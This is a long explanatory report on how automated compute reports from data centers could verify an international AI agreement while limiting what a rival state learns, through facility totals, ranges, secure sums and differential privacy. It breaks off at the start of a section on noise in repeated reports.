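# Data minimization in automated compute reporting through facility totals, threshold flags and information barriers

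## What is a live compute report, and what is it meant to catch?

A live compute report is a message that a data center automatically sends every hour or every day about how much work its artificial intelligence (AI) chips have done. Researchers have proposed using these reports to check compliance with an international agreement that limits AI development. The host state is the state whose data centers send the reports, the operator is the company or agency that runs a data center, and the inspector is the rival state or international body that receives the reports. The inspector needs enough detail to notice a violation, but the host state wants to share as little as possible because the same detail could be useful to a rival.

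Data minimization here means limiting reports to what the check requires. An operator could send a facility total, one figure for the whole data center over a stated period, such as the energy it drew in a day. It could send a threshold flag, a yes/no message showing only whether a measured quantity has passed an agreed limit. Or the two sides could install an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and outputs only the kind of answer they have agreed to share. Nuclear inspectors designed such devices to check warheads.

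No international system of compute reporting operates today in any of these forms, but demand for something like it has grown. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The office cites their statement to support a bill on self-improving AI.

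Four studies contain most of the detailed thinking about how states could check an AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a state might locate another state's chips and confirm that they are not running a large training job, and concludes that most of the methods need years of research first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checking, three technical and three reliant on people such as whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report,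 rates rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. All four are analyses on paper, and none tested a monitoring system in a working data center.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Developers use these chips mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data until the model performs well, and it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. The same chip can usually do either, so you can't tell how chips are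 being used just by counting them.

The computing used for a model is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts also need a common measure for hardware. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives the size of developers' fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

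FLOP can be converted to chip-hours using a chip's speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed in a number format common in training. If a real run gets 40% of that, one chip delivers about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish the run in about 29 days, and one of 10,000 in nine or ten months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. On the same assumptions, the whole 2025 fleet could finish the run in under two days.

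### Why treaty proposals count computing

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power is physical. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons to focus verification on computing power. Advanced AI requires large amounts of it. Large computing sites are easy to spot. Chips can be withheld, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Engineers can measure computing in agreed units. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

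The argument is weakest in linking computing to danger. A limit on FLOP is a stand-in for a limit on what models can do, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. Baker and colleagues concede that an inspector could confirm beyond doubt that a run stayed below X operations and still not know whether the rule dealt with the risk. Compute reports can show compliance with a limit, but choosing that limit is a separate problem that needs revisiting.

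### The path of one report

A hypothetical data center has 20,000 AI chips, which gives it 480,000 available chip-hours per day. Each chip, or a meter attached to its server, records how long the chip was busy and how much power it drew, and the operator's software collects these records. For one day, the operator's log shows 250,000 chip-hours of inference, 200,000 of a declared training run and 10,000 of idle time, leaving 20,000 unaccounted for. The operator sends the agreed figures to an agency of the host state, which checks them, removes anything the agreement does not call for, and forwards the rest. The inspector then compares the forwarded figures with the site's declaration and the treaty limit.

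Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what the chips did, lets the inspector test it, and then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the example, thirty days of unexplained time come to 600,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what a 10^26 run needs. The argument holds only if the registry is accurate, and an operator could record a forbidden run as inference.

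Much of the data needed for a live compute report already exists. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies renting out computing keep billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. These are probably enough to estimate how much computing a job consumed and whether it was large-scale training. But in that paper's scheme, the cloud company monitors its customers for its own government. Under a treaty, the operator and the host state may themselves be cheating, and they control every step before the report reaches the inspector. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore treats self-reporting as no substitute for outside checks, and mentions power meters that detect tampering as one example of equipment that operators could add to existing sites.

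### Live reports and yearly declarations

The traditional alternative is an annual declaration. Under a US bill from Reps. Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, any AI data center larger than 50 megawatts would have to file yearly figures on its environmental impact with the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A yearly filing would give an inspector a baseline of sites to visit and chips to count, but it would be poorly suited to catching a training run. The 29-day run worked out above could start and finish between two declarations, and the inspector would learn of it, if at all, when the model was already in use.

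Yearly figures also become outdated. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Live reporting keeps the figures current but requires many more messages, each of which may reveal sensitive information.

### What the law requires

US law came closest to compute reporting under President Biden. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed mandatory reports on advanced models and computing clusters, as Shepardson reported for Reuters in *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) places the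 revocation at the start of his administration's resistance to controls on the technology. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP and required developers who crossed it to notify the European Commission.

The American threshold of 10^26 remained in use after the order ended. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with the same threshold, which would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act also uses it, and counts later substantial modifications along with the original run, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers that cross it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. All of these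 measures use the threshold to determine which developers have duties, and none requires anyone to meter a data center.

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three requires regular compute reports, although the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal center make companies comply with limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing. Another federal proposal, the Data Center Oversight Act, covers ownership, energy and water, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power* (Edwards, 2026).

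The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would have the leading developers publish monthly reports on how much computing goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, with independent evaluators to verify them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). These would be regular compute reports, but they would come from developers rather than data centers. A run can also take 29 days, so it could start and finish between two monthly reports.

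### Four violations

An AI agreement could forbid many things. For compute reporting they come down to four:

1. **More chips than allowed.** The agreement caps the computing capacity of a site or a country, and the host state installs more.
2. **A training run above a limit.** The chips are legal, but one run consumes more FLOP than the agreement permits. The run may not sit in one place. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips across several data centers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, so the inspector may have to add up reports from sites that each look harmless.
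3. **Forbidden work at a declared site.** The number of chips and the amount of computing are both within bounds, but the agreement bans the kind of work, for instance unlicensed training that the operator has logged as inference. California's proposed cap on the share of computing that goes to self-improving AI is a rule of this type.
4. **An undeclared site.** The host state runs AI chips at a place it has never told the inspector about.

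Reports from declared sites cannot reveal an undeclared one, however detailed and honest they are. A sudden drop in a declared site's chip count might prompt questions about where the chips went, but chips that never passed through a declared site leave no trace in these reports. This limit applies equally to full per-chip records, facility totals, threshold flags and information barriers, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

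The limit is still serious because a great deal of computing sits outside the best-known sites. According to Epoch AI figures that Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, more than 60 very large data centers, built or under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, could jointly carry out a large run.

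Finding hidden sites requires other evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, and they list ways around each, such as building underground or placing the data center inside a power plant. Satellite analysis can work well on a site that nobody is hiding. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who knew where to look, used images and public documents to estimate that the Inner Mongolia campus has up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment for AI. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than look for secret buildings, which seems more likely to work while so few factories make advanced chips.

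### Two kinds of error

Detection probability and the false-alarm rate measure how well a report detects violations at declared sites. Detection probability is the chance that a violation of a given size triggers a flag within a given time. The false-alarm rate is the chance that permitted activity triggers a flag within a given time.

Suppose an inspector monitors 50 data centers, one of which is running a forbidden training job. Each month, the test has a 90% chance of flagging the guilty site and a 2% chance of flagging any given innocent one. If results are independent from month to month, the chance of catching the violation within two months is 99%, but a 29-day run would be over by then, so the relevant chance is 90%. Under the same assumption, an innocent site has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 49 innocent sites, the inspector should expect about one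 false flag a month and 0.9 true ones. If the inspector treated every flag as proof, slightly more than half of the accusations would be against innocent operators.

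## What could a rival learn from detailed compute data?

An inspector could reduce both kinds of error by asking for more data. A minute-by-minute record of every chip's activity would make a forbidden training run hard to disguise as ordinary work, but it would also show a rival state the details of work that the agreement permits.

### The ladder of detail

The data center in the earlier example has 20,000 chips and uses 200,000 chip-hours a day on a declared training run. The table lists six kinds of report it could send, from most to least detailed, and what a rival could probably work out from each.

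| Report | Model design | Training runs | Customer demand and spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip counters | How the developer splits a model across chips | Start, pauses and end, to the minute | Minute by minute, perhaps for each customer |
| Power readings many times a second | Rough size of the model | Start, pauses and end, to the second | Minute by minute |
| Hourly facility totals | Very little | Start, length and size of large runs | Daily and weekly pattern |
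| Monthly facility totals | Nothing | Hints of very large runs | Monthly average |
| National totals | Nothing | Almost nothing | National average |
| Yes/no flag | Nothing | Whether something passed the limit | Almost nothing |

Per-chip counters record each chip's activity, such as how busy its arithmetic units are and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Reading ten counters per chip once a minute would produce 8.6 billion figures a month from this one site. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so developers split them across many. Knowing how to split a model well is valuable, and the traffic between chips would expose much of that knowledge. The counters would also show how often hardware fails and how quickly the operator recovers.

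A single power meter produces far less data, but a rival could still learn something about the model from it. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and then exchange results, and they tend to draw less power while they wait for one another. Suppose a meter read ten times a second shows a dip every 12 seconds, once per step. The run occupies about 8,300 chips, which perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per step at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the rival guesses that a step covers 10 to 40 million tokens, the model has somewhere between 170 and 670 billion parameters in use for each token. Several jobs sharing one meter would widen this already wide range, but one or two leaked details could narrow it.

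Hourly totals hide individual training steps but still reveal training runs. Compute use for inference rises and falls with users' waking hours, while a training run's use is nearly constant. If the number of busy chips jumps by 8,300 one afternoon and drops by the same number 60 days later, a rival comparing successive totals can estimate the run at about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and guess that a new model is coming. The remaining daily pattern shows how quickly the operator's business is growing.

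A monthly total removes that pattern. It might show only that the chips were busy for 14.1 million of 14.4 million available chip-hours, which leaves 2% spare. From the spare capacity, a rival could estimate how much computing the host state could redirect in a crisis without taking any from customers. A national total hides differences between sites, but an inspector who receives nothing else won't know which site to visit. A daily threshold flag gives about 30 yes/no answers a month, nearly all "no" if the operator complies.

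None of these reports labels a job as military. A rival would have to infer military use from timing or place, and hourly totals would be enough for that. For example, use might surge during a naval exercise, or a site with no commercial customers might run at full load.

Detailed compute data could also help a rival plan an attack. Live figures for each site would show which one is doing the most important work and when an interruption would do the most damage. After an attack, they would also show whether it had succeeded. Reports would add little about where large data centers are, because these are already hard to hide.

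### The transparency-security trade-off

A host state that fears this exposure may refuse monitoring, and its rival may then refuse the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that both sides should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong for less money than an arms race. The lack of such deals is usually explained by fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, so something else must make states unwilling to allow this.

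Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal must meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of detection must be high enough that cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of one secret attempt to arm, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with what it gets under punishment. S is the total value the deal saves for both sides, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the attempt is detected or because it succeeds, which becomes obvious at once and also ends the deal. With invented values of δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, k = 0.5, S = 10 and G = 60, the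 deal needs τ to be at least 50%. If G rises to 75, τ must be at least 67%.

The security requirement sets the most monitoring that the host state can safely allow. Beyond that point, monitoring would expose so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If exposure rises steeply with access, even the least monitoring that deters cheating exceeds this maximum, and no deal is possible. An appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results are the same.

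The model also supports data minimization in theory. If monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if detection is imperfect. Cutting data therefore helps when it lowers exposure more than it lowers detection, but the agreement fails if the inspector can no longer detect the minimum it requires. The model assumes that monitoring never flags a compliant state. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

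They test the argument on three sets of negotiations, over arms races that make up almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office that had concealed the programs. The same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.
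- **The great powers between the world wars.** They agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, because civilian factories and planes could quickly serve military purposes. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- **The Cold War.** Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had made the missiles easier to count. For mobile intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type. The treaty followed in 1987.

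Other scholars have explained some of these cases differently. One common account is that Saddam kept his weapons status ambiguous to deter Iran, though Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for this. Earlier work on the Cold War blamed domestic politics for blocking agreements. Coe and Vaynman respond that hawks could block them only because any monitoring strong enough to satisfy the hawks would have exposed too much.

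The missile treaty is harder for the theory to explain. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger. So how severe the trade-off is depends partly on political judgment, and researchers have to learn that judgment from the same officials who accept or reject the deal. This makes the theory difficult to test, but it also means a host state's fears can ease without new technology. An analysis in War on the Rocks similarly finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

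For AI, the theory predicts a severe trade-off if reports are detailed. Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble when other secrets are "colocated" with what is being inspected, and when a forbidden activity closely resembles a permitted one. The same AI chips can train a forbidden model, handle a bank's customer queries and process images for an air force. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian uses of such technology.

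Coe and Vaynman suggest three things could ease the trade-off. A third party could see everything and announce only whether the state complied, if both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep spies out. States with more open societies should find it easier to check each other. Better sensors could also let a state monitor its rival without asking for cooperation, as already happens with data centers.

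### What outsiders can already see

A report exposes only what a rival does not already know, and outsiders can learn a good deal about a site's capacity without it. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus. The northern buildings had few cooling towers, so they probably did not hold powerful AI chips. On four other buildings, the analysts identified and counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred the power of the equipment inside. Colored ghosting around the fans, a sign of motion, suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

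The images could not show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B model. Together these equal 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper bound is almost four times the lower one, so a rival would still learn something from the operator's exact chip count.

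Epoch AI's power estimates are tighter than that, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Methodology*. But analysts once mistook one type of cooling unit for another and credited a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Knowing how a site uses its capacity is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than activity. Such images do not show racks or fan speeds, and cars in the parking lot mean only that staff are probably there. Epoch AI also finds that the arrangement between a data center's owner and the AI companies renting it is often secret.

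Outside estimates of timing are also coarse. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, lists one building as not yet at full capacity on March 5, 2026, and as operational on May 12. The 29-day training run from the earlier example could fit between those dates twice. Governments may do better with infrared satellites and spies, but from outside, a building where chips are training a forbidden model looks much like one where they are answering users.

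A host state reveals relatively little to a rival by declaring the capacity of a large, known site. It reveals more by reporting how the site's compute is used, but usage is also the information an inspector most needs to catch an oversized or forbidden training run.

A rival would also learn more from a compute report in countries where governments publish less. US developers must file permits that can include blueprints and the number of backup generators, and many local governments post them online. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Outsiders can estimate national totals from other evidence, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does so in H100-equivalents.

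### States, companies and users

The host state worries mainly that detailed compute data will reveal military use, spare capacity and targets. Companies worry about trade secrets such as model design, release dates and customer demand, especially if the rival's government might pass them to its own AI industry. These interests can conflict. A government might agree to disclose a company's demand figures to get a treaty, or hide a military project inside commercial totals against the company's wishes. If one customer rents a whole site, even a facility total reveals how much computing that customer uses.

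Users mostly care about content, meaning the text, files and training data they entrust to a data center. None of the six reports in the table includes content, but checking what kind of work was done might require it. Baker and colleagues see much of verification as identifying which models, data and code an operator used, so that inspectors can test them. They warn that verification without restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralize power. One of their safeguards is to cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt small users.

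US law already separates usage records from content. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, applies that distinction to AI. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the phone company. Lu argues by analogy that the government could probably obtain routine records of how much computing a customer bought and used. Encrypted content would probably stay protected, but courts have not settled the question for cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a right to privacy.

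Free-speech law also favors limiting reports to plain facts. Lu expects courts to accept a rule that makes companies report when a training run took place and how much computing it used. A rule that makes them judge whether a model could be used maliciously would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, and an order to build decryption tools would probably count as compelled speech. That order could also be hard to carry out, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer services designed to keep even their own staff from reading customers' data.

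Per-chip counters and rapid power readings come closest to exposing a model's design to a rival state, yet the law would probably protect them less because they contain no content. Courts might eventually give them more protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house, but the decision rested mainly on the special status of the home. Lu's analysis also concerns disclosure to the US government, and US privacy law was not written for foreign inspectors. A treaty would therefore need its own limits on how finely the inspector may measure and on who may see the results.

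## How much does a facility total hide?

How much a facility total hides depends on how the operator builds the figure and how often it sends a new one.

### Building the figure

Suppose a data center has 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 16,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast. In one week the H100s are busy for 6.53 million chip-hours and the newer chips for 2.16 million. The operator multiplies the newer chips' hours by 2.5 to get 5.4 million H100-equivalent hours, then adds the H100s' hours for a total of 11.93 million. Together the chips are equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which could supply 16.8 million hours in a week. The site therefore used just over 71% of its capacity, which the operator reports as 71%.

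Converting to one unit hides the mix of chips, and adding them up hides which chips were busy. A weekly average smooths out the difference between day and night. Rounding to a whole percentage point hides changes of a few hundred chips.

The two sides would have to agree on the conversion in advance, because no single ratio is correct. Nvidia's B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no circuits for, the B200 performs about 4.5 times as many operations per second as the H100 in its own fastest format. If the agreement fixed the ratio at 2.3, an operator that switched to 4-bit numbers could do about twice the arithmetic its total showed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose every two weeks how they divide their computing between purposes, with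 the conversion ratios published alongside.

Reports also need a rule for whether idle chips count toward capacity. Dean and Larsen put spares, broken equipment and racks that have not started work in a separate idle category. If the operator in the example excluded 5,000 spares from its capacity, the same week's work would come to 75% of capacity instead of 71%.

### Subtracting one week from the next

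From a single report of 71%, a rival can learn only that the equivalent of about 71,000 H100s was busy on average. If the next week's report is 93%, the operator has probably started a new job on about 22,000 H100-equivalents. Rounding shifts each figure by at most half a point, so the true increase is between 21,000 and 23,000. A burst of customer demand could also explain the increase, but customers rarely take up another fifth of a site within a week. If the figure stays at 93% for five weeks and then returns to 71%, the rival can estimate the job at 770,000 chip-days, or about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

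Statisticians call this differencing. The first 71,000 chips do the same work in both weeks, so their contribution cancels out and the rival doesn't need to know anything about them. Much of the measurement error cancels too. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could hold the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%. If a site's meters read 6% too high every week, the rival would misjudge the site's level by about four percentage points, but the size of the new job by little more than one point.

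Overlapping totals allow the same inference. If a host state reports a national total and separate figures for every site but one, anyone with the reports can find the last site's figure by subtraction. The agreement's drafters have to check what the reports reveal when combined with each other and with any figures the host state already publishes for other reasons.

### One large customer

A total also hides little if one customer accounts for most of it. Suppose one AI company uses 60,000 of the 71,000 busy chips. A rival that attributes the whole total to this company overestimates its use by 18%. The second-largest customer, with 6,000 chips, can subtract its own use and get 65,000, which is only 8% too high. Changes over time are even easier to attribute, since a jump of 22,000 chips in the total is unlikely to come from the other customers, who use 11,000 between them.

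Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish sales figures for an industry with one big firm. Many apply the p% rule, which withholds a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent. With p set at 10, the rule would withhold the total in this example. An inspector could hardly accept that, because a single developer often fills a large AI data center, and the rule would remove the most important sites from the reports. The alternative is to merge the site's figure with those of other sites, but then the inspector would not know where a change took place.

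### Longer periods and wider ranges

The simplest remedy for differencing is to report less often. The five-week job above raises a weekly figure by 22 points, but a quarterly figure by about 8 and an annual one by about 2. Less frequent reports would hide a forbidden run of the same size equally well, and they would also reach the inspector later. A run of 10^26 FLOP that took over the whole site for the first 29 days of a quarter would be finished two months before the report arrived.

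An operator can delay its reports without making them less detailed. It could record weekly figures but hand them over a year later, and in the meantime send a commitment for each one, a short cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change to the record. The delay would prevent a rival from using the figures to follow a crisis or choose a target. But the rival would eventually get a full history of the operator's training runs, and an inspector would learn of a violation a year late.

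The operator could also report a range. With ranges 20 points wide, the example site would move from "60 to 80%" to "80 to 100%", and a rival would learn only that use had risen by anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points. But the operator could add as many as 20,000 chips' worth of work without leaving a range. At 40% efficiency, those chips could complete a 10^26 run in about five months. Ranges also hide small changes less well near a boundary. If a site's use hovers around 80%, a change of a few hundred chips could move it between the two ranges.

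The chemical industry has reported in ranges since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Schedule 3 of the convention covers chemicals such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use in large amounts to make plastics. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year to declare its output in one of five ranges. The lowest range covers 30 to 200 tonnes, the next three end at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes, and the highest has no upper limit.

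The declaration goes to the Technical Secretariat, the convention's inspection body. Other member states can ask the Secretariat for a list of declared sites, with their addresses and the chemicals they make, but the list leaves out even the range.

Such wide ranges are workable because inspectors can visit. The lowest range ends at 200 tonnes, and sites that make more than that are open to random inspection at 120 hours' notice. Inspectors check in particular that the site is not making any of the far more dangerous chemicals on Schedule 1, which doesn't require knowing the exact tonnage. A compute agreement would depend more on the number itself. If a site could declare "10,000 to 100,000 chips in use", it could go from the bottom of the range to the top and complete a 10^26 run in about a month without changing its declaration.

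The convention also has overlapping totals. Each member state declares its national production of every Schedule 3 chemical as a quantity rather than a range. If a single plant makes all of a country's phosgene, the national figure reveals that plant's output to anyone who holds both declarations, even though the plant's own declaration gives only a range.

### Adding sites together

Several sites can report a joint total without revealing their own figures to anyone, including the inspector. They can do this with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from inputs that the participants keep secret. A sum is one of the easiest results to calculate this way. Suppose sites A, B and C have 71,000, 40,000 and 55,000 busy chips. Working in thousands, each site splits its figure into three random-looking numbers whose sum equals the figure when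 only the last three digits are kept. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other sites.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A (71) | 312 | 845 | 914 |
| Site B (40) | 507 | 118 | 415 |
| Site C (55) | 690 | 233 | 132 |
| Sum, last three digits | 509 | 196 | 461 |

Each site adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,166, and the last three digits give the correct total, 166,000 chips. A single piece is a random number, so no site can work out another site's figure from what it receives. Two sites that cooperate can still work out the third site's figure by subtracting their own from the total.

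An inspector who sees only the total cannot tell where in the facility a change occurred. The inspector also has no assurance that the inputs are true, because the method hides false figures as well as true ones. Cryptographically signed meter readings would help if the inspector trusted the meters.

The joint total may still reveal a large job. Suppose ten sites of 100,000 chips each report together, and each site's use normally varies by about 2,000 chips from week to week. If the variations are independent, they partly cancel, and the total varies by only about 6,300 chips. A new job on 22,000 chips would stand out within a week or two.

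Secure sums are most useful between participants who distrust one another, such as competing companies or several states. If operators are willing to show their figures to a government, the government can add them up itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), for example, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, as well as details such as floor area and installed power. The Commission sees every report, and each member state sees those from its own territory. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the European Union.

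The regulation only partly protects the figures of individual sites in small groups. A country's average efficiency for one type or size of data center is published only if at least three sites are in that category. With two, each operator could work out the other's figure. This minimum does not cover a country's total energy use, so where only one site reports, the national total is that site's consumption. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so it would group an 11-megawatt site with a 286-megawatt campus like Huawei's at Horinger.

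The secrecy of the individual reports is disputed. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the confidentiality clause, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. A month later, Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to drop it. Even with confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of their data reliable, so the totals hide more than the regulation was meant to hide.

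In September 2026 the European Commission proposed public ratings for individual sites, subject to two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which grades each site from A to G on two ratios. One is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and a ratio of 1.15 or less earns an A. Because a tiny site and a huge one can get the same grade, the label shows how efficient a site is without revealing how much computing it does. An earlier draft from March, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), exempts data centers that work exclusively for defense and civil protection. A rival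 state would be unlikely to accept that exemption in an arms agreement.

### Adding random noise

The remaining remedy is to add a random number to each total before it leaves the site. Differential privacy is the standard way to define how much protection this gives. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let D and D′ be two versions of a site's records that differ only in one protected item, for example one customer's job, which appears in D but not in D′. A reporting method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible reports,

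Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The presence of the job can make any given report at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without it. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so a rival who sees the report learns almost nothing about whether the job exists. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 5 it is 148, which is very little protection.

To meet the definition for a single total, the operator can add noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one protected item can change the total. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 times the scale. At ε = 1, the operator needs noise of about 700 chips to protect customers who use up to 500 chips. That is less than 1% of the total at a site of 100,000 chips, so the new job on 22,000 chips would remain easy to see.

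Hiding the 22,000-chip job itself takes noise of about 31,000 chips. Under the definition, a forbidden job of that size can then make a flag at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without the job, so the detection probability is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the inspector would catch at most 5.4% of violations. The test described earlier, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms, is possible only if ε is at least 3.8. This limit holds however the inspector analyzes the report, and also applies to noisy threshold flags.

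Noise therefore works well when the activity the host state wants to keep secret is much smaller than the violations the inspector is looking for. It can protect ordinary customers, but it can't hide a permitted training run from a rival and still expose a forbidden one of the same size.

### Noise in report after report

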